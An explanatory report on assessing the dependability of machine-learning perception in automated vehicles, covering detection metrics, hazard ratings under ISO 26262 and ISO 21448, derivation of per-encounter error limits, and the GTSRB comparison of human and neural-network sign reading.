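# Dependability Assessment for Machine-Learning Perception in Automated Driving

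## Background: camera perception, learned models and what dependability means

Dependability assessment of machine-learning perception means judging whether the software that recognises signs, pedestrians and other objects for an automated vehicle errs rarely enough, and harmlessly enough, for use on public roads. This software, called the perception component, turns sensor data into a description of the vehicle's surroundings, which the rest of the driving system acts on. For camera images it usually consists of neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on example images instead of writing rules. Training works well for recognising things that nobody can define precisely, but it leaves safety engineers without much of what they normally rely on. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning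 in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) is an early outline of a safety argument for such networks.

Two objects serve as examples below: a sign with a speed limit of 30 km/h, and a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

### From the camera image to the driving decision

Light from both objects passes through a lens and a mosaic of colour filters onto the image sensor. An image signal processor then reconstructs full colour and balances bright and dark areas. Each of these parts can degrade the image. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) traces image defects to causes such as lens damage, dead pixels and errors in the processor's algorithms.

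The result is a grid of pixels, and the sign may fill very few of them. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, a study from the chip maker Qualcomm, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) report that a sign 200 m away can be as small as 10 × 10 pixels. Its width in the image doubles each time the distance halves, so the same sign is about 40 pixels wide at 50 m.

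A detector network takes in the whole image and returns rectangles, called bounding boxes, around the objects it finds. A box provides most of what the car needs to know about the pedestrian, and Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes the network's output as a two- or three-dimensional box. The car also needs to know the number on the sign. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) presents Edge-TSR, a system that uses separate networks to find signs and identify their type. Its detector marks signs of any type. The software widens each box by a fifth on every side, cuts it out of the image and passes it to a second network, the classifier, which chooses among 41 types of Indian traffic sign. Other systems detect and classify in one pass.

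A typical camera delivers 30 images a second, and a network's outputs for successive images do not always agree. Tracking links the boxes that belong to one physical object. Edge-TSR runs its networks on every third frame, carries the boxes forward in between, and labels each sign with the most frequent of its last five classifications. Once a label has come up often enough, with a high enough average confidence, the software locks it, and only repeated classifications with clearly higher confidence can replace it. A wrong label can also be locked, and is then as hard to replace as a correct one. Combining frames in this way raised classification accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over single-frame classification.

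Signs and pedestrians also move differently in the image. A pedestrian's path across the image depends mostly on the pedestrian's own movement, and Lazar and colleagues consider constant speed a reasonable assumption for it. A sign stands still, but its image grows and moves outward faster and faster as the car approaches. Lazar and colleagues therefore gave their tracker two motion models, one with constant acceleration and one with changing acceleration.

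A correctly read sign may not apply to the vehicle if it is meant for an exit lane or a parallel road. Lazar and colleagues filter out signs that lie away from the drivable area, face the other way, or are more than 100 m ahead, a distance covered in about 3.3 seconds at 30 m/s. A further classifier checks whether the remaining signs apply to the vehicle's path. The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts this interpretation as part of traffic sign recognition.

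The planner, the software that chooses speed and path, receives the perception results as a list, for example: a speed limit of 30 from here on, and a pedestrian 25 m ahead, two metres to the right, walking towards the lane. It does not re-examine the camera images. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, and neither radar nor lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detects them, the car will not brake for them.

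### Training, confidence and errors

Training starts with images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled their classes. An algorithm runs the network on a batch of these images, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many thousands of times. Mishra and colleagues worked with 14,044 labelled signs, while Lazar and colleagues had access to 142 million labelled objects from more than 60 countries.

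For each sign, the classifier produces one number between 0 and 1 per class, and the numbers add up to 1. Its answer is the class with the highest number, and that number is the confidence score. Training alone does not guarantee that the score is an accurate probability, meaning that answers with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Detectors also give each box a score, and developers choose a threshold below which the system drops the detection. Raising the threshold removes more phantom objects but also more real ones.

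A false negative is an object that is present but not reported, such as a pedestrian for whom the detector returns no box. A false positive is a reported object that is not there, such as a person pictured on an advertising poster who is reported as a pedestrian. When scoring takes the class into account, a 30 speed-limit sign read as 80 counts as both a false negative for the 30 sign and a false positive for an 80 sign.

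To decide whether a reported box matches a real object, testers compute the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted box P and the true box T divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area(P ∩ T) / area(P ∪ T)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Mishra and colleagues count a detection as a match if its IoU is at least 0.5, a common threshold. Small objects are more likely to miss this threshold because the same position error lowers their IoU more. If the predicted box for a 10 × 10 pixel sign is shifted sideways by 4 pixels, the overlap is 60 pixels out of a combined 140, so the IoU is 0.43 and the sign counts as missed. The same shift on a 100 × 100 pixel box gives an IoU of 0.92.

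With TP for the number of correct matches, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, the usual summary figures are:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reports that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects found.
- Miss ratio = FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus recall.

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall into one number by averaging precision over all levels of recall as the threshold varies, and often over several IoU limits.

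These figures are hard to interpret without knowing which images they were measured on. Lazar and colleagues report a miss ratio of 0.49% for their complete pipeline over 221,068 recorded sequences. On a separate selection of difficult scenes, their detector without the rest of the pipeline missed 27% of the signs. AP fell from 0.55 to 0.38 when they applied a detector they had trained on European images to their own worldwide collection, which was recorded with the same sensor configuration.

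Mishra and colleagues found a similar drop after a much smaller change in the data. They ran three published sign-recognition models on still images from Indian roads at night, then on video, most of it from the same recordings as the stills. AP at an IoU of 0.5 fell by 20 to 30 percentage points, and the model that did best on still images fell from 94.5% to 65.7%. The still-image set excluded frames with severe glare or motion blur, conditions that a car has to drive through.

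### Dependability, hazard and risk

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Because the trust must be justified, a sign reader that has never failed is dependable only if someone can give grounds for expecting that to continue. The paper also gives a criterion for deciding whether a system is dependable, which is that it avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable.

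Dependability includes reliability (continuity of correct service), availability (readiness for correct service), integrity (the absence of improper alterations to the system) and safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings). It also includes maintainability, which matters less here. A system can have one of these properties but lack another. For example, a pedestrian detector that switches itself off whenever it rains may be safe if the car then stops, but its availability is poor.

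*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) defines a hazard at the level of the vehicle, as a potential source of harm that arises from the vehicle's hazardous behaviour. The missing box around the pedestrian is therefore an error, and the hazard is the car driving on towards a person. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Some risk always remains, and safety in this vocabulary means the absence of unreasonable risk.

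A safety case is the document in which a developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe it as an explicit argument that connects the list of hazards to the requirements meant to control them, and those requirements to the test results that show the system meets them.

Such an argument holds only for stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which developers design a system. A narrow ODD makes the task easier, since a system for motorways rarely encounters pedestrians. However, according to guidance from the University of York, developers must then also show that the vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold and either reaches a safe state or hands control back to a driver.

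### Malfunctions and functional insufficiencies

A car can behave dangerously because a part malfunctions or because its design has limits. A malfunction is a deviation from the design, such as dead pixels on the camera sensor or a shifted mounting that makes the calibration wrong. ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions. Engineers call a limit of the design a functional insufficiency. For example, the camera and computer may work exactly as designed, but low sun washes out the contrast and the detector returns no box for a pedestrian. The low sun is the triggering condition, which turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Replacing the camera with another of the same type would not help, as it could with a malfunction, because the new camera would have the same limit. The newer standard ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies.

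In an example from ISO, a car's automatic emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign on a highway as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the limited accuracy of the perception algorithm. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance on that stretch of road led to the misidentification.

The gap can also be in the specification, as when a system encounters an uncommon road sign that its developers never included. Edge-TSR's classifier has 41 sign types, and the best it can return for any other sign is "unknown".

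The boundary between the two categories is partly a matter of convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but separates them because they need different countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that developers then have to coordinate two sets of safety activities. Causes also combine in practice. Possenti and colleagues use a category of "synergistic" faults for interactions, which would seem to include a scratched lens that scatters light from a low sun across the image.

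### Why established software assurance does not carry over

Engineers develop conventional safety-critical software by refinement. They list the hazards, derive safety requirements from them, design and code to those requirements, and check each stage against the one before. Reviewers read the code, and testers derive their cases from the requirements. Salay and Czarnecki went through this process step by step to see where it fails for learned components.

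The first difficulty is specifying what counts as a pedestrian. The definition "an upright human figure" excludes a child crouching to tie a shoe and includes a mannequin in a shop window. Salay and Czarnecki argue that rules can only partly define such everyday categories, and that examples have to supply the rest. But a training set can't replace a specification, because it contains a finite number of images rather than covering every possible input, and it often includes few of the rare situations that matter most for safety. The literature concludes from this that nobody can fully verify such a component and that its tests are generally incomplete, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports.

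Review also fails, because no single weight among millions has a meaning that a reviewer could check against a requirement, whereas a programmer can explain what a line of code is for.

Salay and Czarnecki measured how much each obstacle limits the verification methods (such as inspection) and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of each group remains usable. With a specification but no readable implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods do. These shares measure how many methods apply, not how many defects each would find. A pedestrian detector lacks both a specification and a readable implementation, and most of the remaining work falls to testing.

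Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suggest in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that developers specify what the training data must cover, along with partial rules, for example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. This kind of rule eliminates some false positives, but it doesn't help find pedestrians the detector misses.

Small changes in the input can also alter the output. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, distinguish a lack of generalisation, meaning unpredictable reactions to new events, from a lack of robustness, meaning inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs. The flickering labels that Edge-TSR has to smooth out show a lack of robustness, since a little blur or a slightly shifted box can change the class given to the same sign in the next frame. A correct output for one image is therefore weak evidence that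 the output for a similar image will be correct. Salay and colleagues note that retraining, even on the same data, can produce a structurally different network, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

### Who can correct an error

How much an error matters depends on whether a driver is monitoring the road. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a joint document of ISO and the engineering association SAE International, sorts systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, commonly called driver assistance, the system steers, controls the speed or does both, while the driver monitors the road throughout. If the dashboard shows 80 where the sign reads 30, an attentive driver ignores it. From Level 3 upwards, which the taxonomy calls automated driving, the system monitors the road. A Level 3 user must be ready to take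 over on request, but a Level 4 or 5 system cannot rely on a user to do so.

Driver supervision is a weaker safeguard than this scheme might suggest. The levels describe roles, and a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. Salay and colleagues warn that people become complacent when they believe an assistance system is smarter than it is. Some errors also leave the driver no time to correct them. For example, emergency braking can respond to a false positive before the driver understands what is happening. At Level 3, the system has to request the takeover, but a detector that completely misses a pedestrian produces nothing that would prompt the request.

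## From a hazard on the road to a requirement on the perception component

Developers work out how rare a perception error must be by starting from the harm it could cause. They identify hazardous events, rate their risk, set a risk limit for the whole vehicle and decide how much of that risk perception errors may contribute. The result is a maximum error rate that testers can compare with measured performance.

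### Rating the hazardous event

A hazardous event is a hazard in a particular driving situation, such as a car running a stop sign while a lorry crosses the junction. Under ISO 26262, developers rate each event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). It describes how often the vehicle is in the situation, not how often a component fails.
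- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, which determines how strict the development process must be. Only S3, E4 and C3 together give D, and each step down on any scale lowers the result by one level. The level below A is QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full table.

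Three sign errors in a Level 4 car might receive these ratings, which are illustrative:

| Error | Hazardous event | Ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign missed | Car enters the junction in front of crossing traffic | S3, E3, C3 | ASIL C |
| 30 read as 50 | Someone steps out and the car is too fast to stop | S3, E2, C3 | ASIL B |
| 80 read as 30 | Car slows abruptly with another car close behind | S2, E3, C1 | QM |

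A classifier's accuracy score counts a missed stop sign and a speed limit of 30 misread as 50 as one error each. The missed stop sign is dangerous whenever there is crossing traffic. Misreading the speed limit nearly triples the braking distance, but causes harm only if someone is in the vehicle's path.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rate five general limitations of neural networks rather than single errors: poor generalisation, high computing demand, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They rate late outputs C3, because no driver could override them in time, and implausible outputs such as phantom obstacles C2. They also carry out a security analysis based on how feasible an attack is rather than how often a situation occurs. An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign chooses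 the time and place, so traffic statistics don't predict the error rate. However, one rating per limitation cannot separate a missed stop sign from a misread speed limit, so the method is more useful as a checklist of causes than as a source of error limits.

### Hazards from components rated QM

Analysts can overlook a hazard because it is rated QM. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analyse a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their example, the car is on a similar road next to a motorway, but the perception software mistakenly places it on the motorway. The car offers the function, and the driver accepts. They rate the possible collision S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM.

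Under ISO 21448, the same event needs further analysis because its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. That risk evaluation excludes exposure, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes, so developers cannot dismiss the event on the grounds that the situation is rare.

Abbaspour and colleagues assume, rather than measure, that the remaining risk is too high, so the example shows only a gap in procedure. They then derive requirements for the motorway check, including at least 99% correct classifications and at most one false classification in ten hours. These two limits are inconsistent if every output counts as a classification. The software must produce at least five confidence scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. An error limit therefore needs a stated unit, such as an output,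 an hour or an encounter with a sign.

### Acceptance criteria

ISO 21448 distinguishes acceptance criteria from validation targets. Patel and Jung (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that an acceptance criterion represents the absence of unreasonable risk, and a validation target is a value developers use to argue that the vehicle meets that criterion. Developers can use both to derive performance targets for individual elements, such as a limit on how often a detector reports objects that do not exist.

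Several principles can justify an acceptance criterion:

- A positive risk balance requires automated vehicles to cause fewer crashes than human drivers do.
- Minimum endogenous mortality requires a technology to add very little to the death rate people already face.
- *Globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. It is hard to apply where no comparable system exists.
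- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) requires developers to keep reducing risk as long as the effort is proportionate.

ALARP sets no fixed limit on the error rate. A classifier that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can build at reasonable cost and still be far too dangerous for a driverless car. A classifier that meets a fixed limit may also still make errors that its developers could easily remove. A safety case can therefore argue separately that the error rate is below a fixed limit, with a stated statistical confidence, and that developers have done everything reasonably practicable to lower it.

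Developers support the numerical claim by testing the network on representative data they have not used before. They support the ALARP claim through careful choices in training and analysing the network, and can stop when further effort brings little improvement. Keeping the claims separate prevents developers from offering a long list of good practices in place of a measured error rate.

### From accident statistics to an error limit

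*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle et al., 2022) derives a limit for motorway driving from a comparison with human drivers. German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one about every 130,000 hours. One of the paper's targets for the automated car is one every million hours.

A missed vehicle ahead leads to a collision only if it is braking or the car is closing in on it. Drone recordings of German motorway traffic show cars in such situations about 20% of the time. If λ is the collision rate, λₚ the rate of severe misses and pₛ the share of time in dangerous situations, then:

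λ = λₚ × pₛ, so λₚ = 10⁻⁶ / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This allows one severe miss in 200,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues assign the entire budget to missed objects because they assume that a separate safety model prevents planning errors and that false alarms matter little on motorways.

The calculation also works in the other direction, from a detector's misses to a collision rate. A lidar detector from the research literature produced three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in all, in 1.4 hours of recordings. From these, the model predicted a severe collision about every 25 minutes. This estimate is pessimistic because the detector worked without camera or radar and the calculation treated every missed vehicle as stationary. However, the calculation also treated misses and dangerous situations as independent, which could make the estimate too low, since heavy rain could make both more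 likely.

For signs, the natural unit is the encounter. Suppose a manufacturer allots a tenth of the target, or 10⁻⁷ severe collisions per hour, to missed stop signs, and another tenth to speed limits read too high. The limit is then:

errors per encounter = allotted collision rate / (encounters per hour × probability that an error causes a severe collision)

If the car encounters two stop signs an hour and one miss in 20 would cause a severe collision, the limit is 10⁻⁷ / (2 × 0.05), or one missed sign in a million. If it encounters five speed-limit signs an hour and one misreading in 10,000 would cause a severe collision, the limit is 10⁻⁷ / (5 × 0.0001), or one misread sign in 5,000. These inputs are invented, but they show that the limits for two sign errors can differ by a factor of 200.

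### From missed frames to a crash

A detector works frame by frame, and most missed frames are harmless. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, therefore add a step between detector errors and crashes. They treat the tolerable crash probability as a budget and divide it among the hazards from the vehicle-level analysis, with a remainder for hazards that the analysis overlooked. For each hazard they define a hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. Then:

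crash probability = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs, the misperception rate is how often a dangerous sequence occurs within it, and the crash rate is how often that sequence ends in a crash. Retraining the network mainly changes the misperception rate, so developers can keep most of the argument.

In the worked case, a car with a lidar detector running at 10 frames a second approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The tracker loses an object after nine consecutive missed frames. Calculations and simulation showed that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five more frames, can then cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, and the longest approach has 55 frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses this template and the same frame counts for a camera detector.

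The lidar detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more misses is at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighting these probabilities by how common each type of scene is gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every junction, junctions 500 m apart, and a crash after every dangerous sequence, and reached a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

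That number is a probability per frame. A car at 40 km/h passes 80 such junctions an hour, so the bound corresponds to about one crash in 125 hours. The assumptions are deliberately cautious and the true rate could be much lower, but this bound could not support a claim of human-level safety. Nearly nine tenths of the bound comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector missed a smaller share of frames there. The 67 test frames were too few to rule out a higher rate, so more data from crowded scenes would lower the bound most.

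### Why a miss rate per frame is not enough

The calculation for the stopped car relies on independent misses, and a stop sign shows how much depends on that. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second. A sign that is legible from 50 m is in view for 3.6 seconds, or 36 frames at 10 frames a second. Suppose the component misses the sign in 10% of frames. If frames were independent, the probability of missing it in all 36 would be:

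0.1³⁶ = 10⁻³⁶

At that rate, a billion cars each passing one stop sign a second would need about two billion times the age of the universe to produce one complete miss.

Now suppose that 1% of stop signs are so dirty or overgrown that the component never recognises them, and that it misses the others in 9.1% of frames. The overall miss rate per frame is still 10%, but the probability of a complete miss is 1%, which is 10,000 times the limit of one in a million from the example above. If the component always missed the same tenth of signs and never missed the rest, the probability of a complete miss would be 10%. The per-frame miss rate is the same in all these cases, so it is not enough to determine the probability of a complete miss.

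Real misses do persist across frames. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue that misses are caused mainly by the object and its surroundings, which change little between frames. In one recording, a detector missed a distant black car for three frames. With an assumed miss rate of 5%, a tracker that treats misses as independent would lower the probability that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11. A tracker that allows for persistent misses would lower it only to 0.875.

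The same applies to signs. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) warn that multiplying error probabilities across frames assumes an independence that usually does not hold. They added artificial defects to image series of approaching signs and kept rain, darkness, haze and dirt constant throughout each series. Only motion blur and artificial backlight could change from frame to frame.

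Salay and colleagues concede that independence between frames fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car in one frame is likely to miss it in every frame. If one stopped car in a thousand were of this kind, the probability of a dangerous sequence would be at least 10⁻³ per approach, ten times their bound. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their model, which treats one miss lasting 500 frames the same as 100 misses of five frames each.

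### Writing the requirement

A usable requirement covers the whole encounter and sets a deadline. Braking from 50 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 48 m, so the component would have to recognise the stop sign almost as soon as it became legible. Firmer braking at 4 m/s² takes 24 m and leaves about 18 of the 36 frames. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, accordingly call for detection ranges that depend on the scenario, with bounds on uncertainty and timing. For the stop sign, the requirement might be:

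*On roads with a limit of up to 50 km/h, the component reports every stop sign that applies to the car's lane at least 30 m before the stop line, and keeps reporting it until the car has stopped. It fails to do so in no more than one encounter in a million.*

Testers also need rules for counting failures. The rules must specify whether a single missed frame in the middle of a track counts, since such a miss may be irrelevant to the driving task, according to *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023). They must also specify which time stamp to use, because giving each output the time of the sensor recording hides the computing delay. Developers can use the formal logic in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) to state conditions across frames, for example that an approaching car in the current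 frame must also exist in the previous one.

A limit on false detections needs a matching limit on misses. Patel and Jung tested lidar detectors that reject uncertain detections. When a threshold chosen under one condition still met a 1% limit on false detections under another, it let through at most 29% of the correct detections, so the planner would not have received the detections of the other cars.

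*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions* (Burton, Hellert and colleagues, 2022) presents requirements as contracts. The component guarantees a level of performance as long as stated assumptions hold, such as those about the quality of the camera signal. A contract for detecting pedestrians has to describe what counts as a pedestrian and state the distances and degrees of occlusion at which the component must detect one.

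Their example of an acceptance criterion is a remaining accuracy rate of 95%, with the remaining errors spread equally across all scenarios. This rate is the share of inputs for which the network detects correctly with a confidence above a threshold, such as 70%. A rate of 95% would be far too low for a detector working alone, but in their design a later stage checks the detections over time and against radar and lidar. The required rate therefore depends on how many errors that stage catches. Spreading the errors equally prevents a good average from hiding a scenario in which the detector often fails, but errors can still persist throughout an encounter with one pedestrian.

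Burton and colleagues think direct measurement can demonstrate a failure rate only in trivial cases. They combine measured rates with tests for specific weaknesses and with evidence that safety measures work, both during development and in operation.

### Are the allotted numbers arbitrary?

Nearly every number in these derivations could have been different. Oboril and colleagues consider a car 10 to 100 times better than a human driver a good target, and that range alone can change the limit tenfold. The share for stop signs in the example above could have been a fifth instead of a tenth. Patel and Jung leave the limit to the vehicle manufacturer, and suggest asking for a reallocation if no rejection threshold can meet the limit on the available data.

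The shares add up to a fixed total, so a larger share for stop signs leaves less for everything else. Developers can also measure most of the other inputs, such as accident rates and the number of signs a car encounters per hour. ISO 21448 also requires monitoring during operation (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025), which gives developers a chance to correct wrong assumptions.

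This reply works for the division of the budget but not for its size. Society has to decide how much safer than a human driver a machine should be, because traffic data cannot settle that question. The share of the budget reserved for overlooked hazards is also hard to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. They note that this assumes data on human-caused crashes also apply to automated cars. An automated car could crash in ways that people rarely do, for example by braking hard for a stop sign printed on an advertisement.

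When the shares are adjustable, a developer who already knows the test results may also be tempted to reallocate the budget until the component passes. Patel and Jung guarded against this by recording and dating the limits before they computed any outcome.

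## Benchmarks that compare machines with human sign readers

A developer who promises that a machine will read signs at least as well as a human driver has to know how well people read them. Researchers measured this in a 2011 competition, where a group of neural networks classified German traffic signs more accurately than the people who took the same test. Later studies have repeated the comparison with other images and newer models, and one research group has turned human performance into a requirement that software can check.

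### The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark

Before 2011, most developers tested their sign classifiers on private image collections, so their results were not comparable. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues in Bochum responded by creating a public data set and competition, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which they describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). More than 20 teams entered an online round, and the final took place at a conference on neural networks.

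The group recorded about ten hours of daytime video on various German roads in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. They then discarded signs with fewer than 30 images and classes with fewer than nine signs, and kept 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign. This left 51,840 images of more than 1,700 signs in 43 classes. The images range from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels.

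A quarter of the images, 12,630, became the test set. The group kept all 30 images of each sign in the same set, because a network that has trained on one image of a sign has an unfair advantage on the others. The competing programs received the test images as separate cropped pictures in random order and assigned each to one of the 43 classes.

Stallkamp and colleagues gave people the same task. For each image, participants saw the original, an enlarged copy, and an enlarged copy with stronger contrast, then clicked on a sign type. In one experiment, 32 people classified about 400 images each, together covering the test set once. Their individual scores are hard to compare because some people received harder images than others. The researchers therefore had eight people classify the same 500 images from outside the test set, and the best of them then classified all 12,630 test images over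 several sessions.

| Reader | Correct | Images misread (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of neural networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best individual | 99.22% | 98 |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% | 146 |
| Single neural network | 98.31% | 213 |
| Random forest (500 decision trees) | 96.14% | 488 |
| Linear classifier | 95.68% | 546 |

The winning committee, from the Swiss institute IDSIA, combined the outputs of many networks. Its developers trained the networks on the original images and four contrast-corrected versions, randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling each image every time they used it.

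Stallkamp and colleagues compared the committee with the best individual using McNemar's test, which considers only the images that exactly one of the two misread. If both were equally good, a split this uneven would occur with a probability of 0.014. The best individual beat every other program by a margin that chance cannot plausibly explain. However, the committee misread only about 30 fewer images than the best individual, which is as many images as the data set contains of a single sign. McNemar's test treats the images as independent, although the test set shows only about 420 different signs.

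### Different readers, different errors

The totals hide how differently people and networks fail. Stallkamp and colleagues also report the percentage of correct answers for groups of similar signs:

| Sign group | Committee | Best individual | Average of 32 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 | 97.63 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.93 |
| End of a restriction | 99.72 | 98.89 | 98.89 |
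| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89 | 100.00 | 99.72 |
| Danger (triangular) | 99.07 | 99.21 | 98.67 |
| Distinctive shape | 99.22 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Speed limit signs accounted for more than 70% of human errors. People recognised the round sign but could not make out the digits in small or blurred images. In most of their other errors, they confused danger signs with similar symbols, such as a curvy road and a crossing deer. They never misread a sign with a distinctive shape.

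More than 15% of the committee's errors came from a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, which a person recognises from its outline alone. The committee misclassified about half the images of this sign, those in which overexposure had washed out most of the yellow centre. Reflections and graffiti caused some of the committee's other errors.

The best individual made no errors on images larger than 45 pixels, and the 32 people made none above 75 pixels. A driver who can't read a distant sign can usually read it a second later, so many of these errors would disappear on the road. The programs did somewhat worse on the largest images, possibly because nearby signs blur as the car passes them. If Stallkamp and colleagues had scored whole encounters instead of single images, the best individual might well have won. The test set can't be used to check this, because its images are shuffled with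 no indication of which ones come from the same approach.

### What the comparison leaves out

Every GTSRB test image is a cropped picture of a sign, so neither people nor programs had to find it. The scores therefore don't count signs that drivers overlook or detectors miss, and a system whose classifier is 99.46% accurate can still fail to recognize a sign because its detector missed it.

Some features of the test put people at a disadvantage. Cropping removed the context that drivers use, such as the type of road or the previous sign. Stallkamp and colleagues point out that dark, blurred or very small images of signs look unfamiliar to people, while the networks had trained on thousands of such images. The people who created the correct labels worked from the full camera images, so the human score measures how often a person looking at a cropped image agrees with a person who saw the whole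 scene.

Other features of the test helped people. They worked with enlarged and contrast-enhanced copies of the images, and Stallkamp and colleagues mention no time limit, whereas a driver gets a few glances while steering and watching traffic. Because some features raised the human scores and others lowered them, the scores are neither an upper nor a lower bound on what drivers achieve.

The images are also easier to classify than images from the full range of German road conditions would be. None come from night drives. Dropping signs with fewer than 30 images removed those in view for less than 1.2 seconds at 25 frames a second, and dropping small classes removed 27 of the 70 sign types, all rare.

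Finally, the score counts every error equally. Stallkamp and colleagues chose this because they considered every sign equally important, however often it appears. However, anyone making a safety argument has to weight errors by the harm they can cause. The committee's advantage is mostly on speed limit signs. Some confusions between these signs are harmless and others could be fatal, but the published percentages do not distinguish between them.

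### Later results on signs

The benchmark's leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and a single network later reached 99.71% accuracy, according to GTSRB's *Results*. The network uses three spatial transformers, layers that learn to straighten and centre the sign. It misclassified about 37 of 12,630 images, which leaves little room to tell better classifiers apart. The leaderboard's human entry is the average, 98.84%, rather than the best individual's 99.22%, which makes the machines' lead look larger.

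More varied data show how much of this success depended on training with German signs. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged public data sets and internet sources into TS-1M, a collection of more than a million images in 454 classes. Of the 19 models they trained on it, the best was CLIP, a vision-language model, which learns to relate images to text. It classified 95.3% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy was 92.9% on classes with fewer than 40 test images and 93.1% on signs smaller than 30 × 30 pixels, compared with 83.8% and 87.7% respectively for ResNet50, an older standard network.

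Zhao and colleagues kept altered copies of an image together when they split the data, but they do not say whether they also kept all images of one physical sign together, which the GTSRB group did. If near-identical frames of a sign ended up on both sides of the split, the 95.3% is too high.

Their tests on unseen regions avoid this problem. In one, they trained the models without GTSRB or any other images from its region, then tested them on GTSRB. The 19 models scored between 90.1% and 95.0%, all below the 95.68% that a simple linear classifier had achieved in 2011 after training on German signs. The comparison is not quite fair to the newer models, which had to choose among 454 classes instead of 43. Even so, a high score on one country's signs is weak evidence of how well a model will read another country's.

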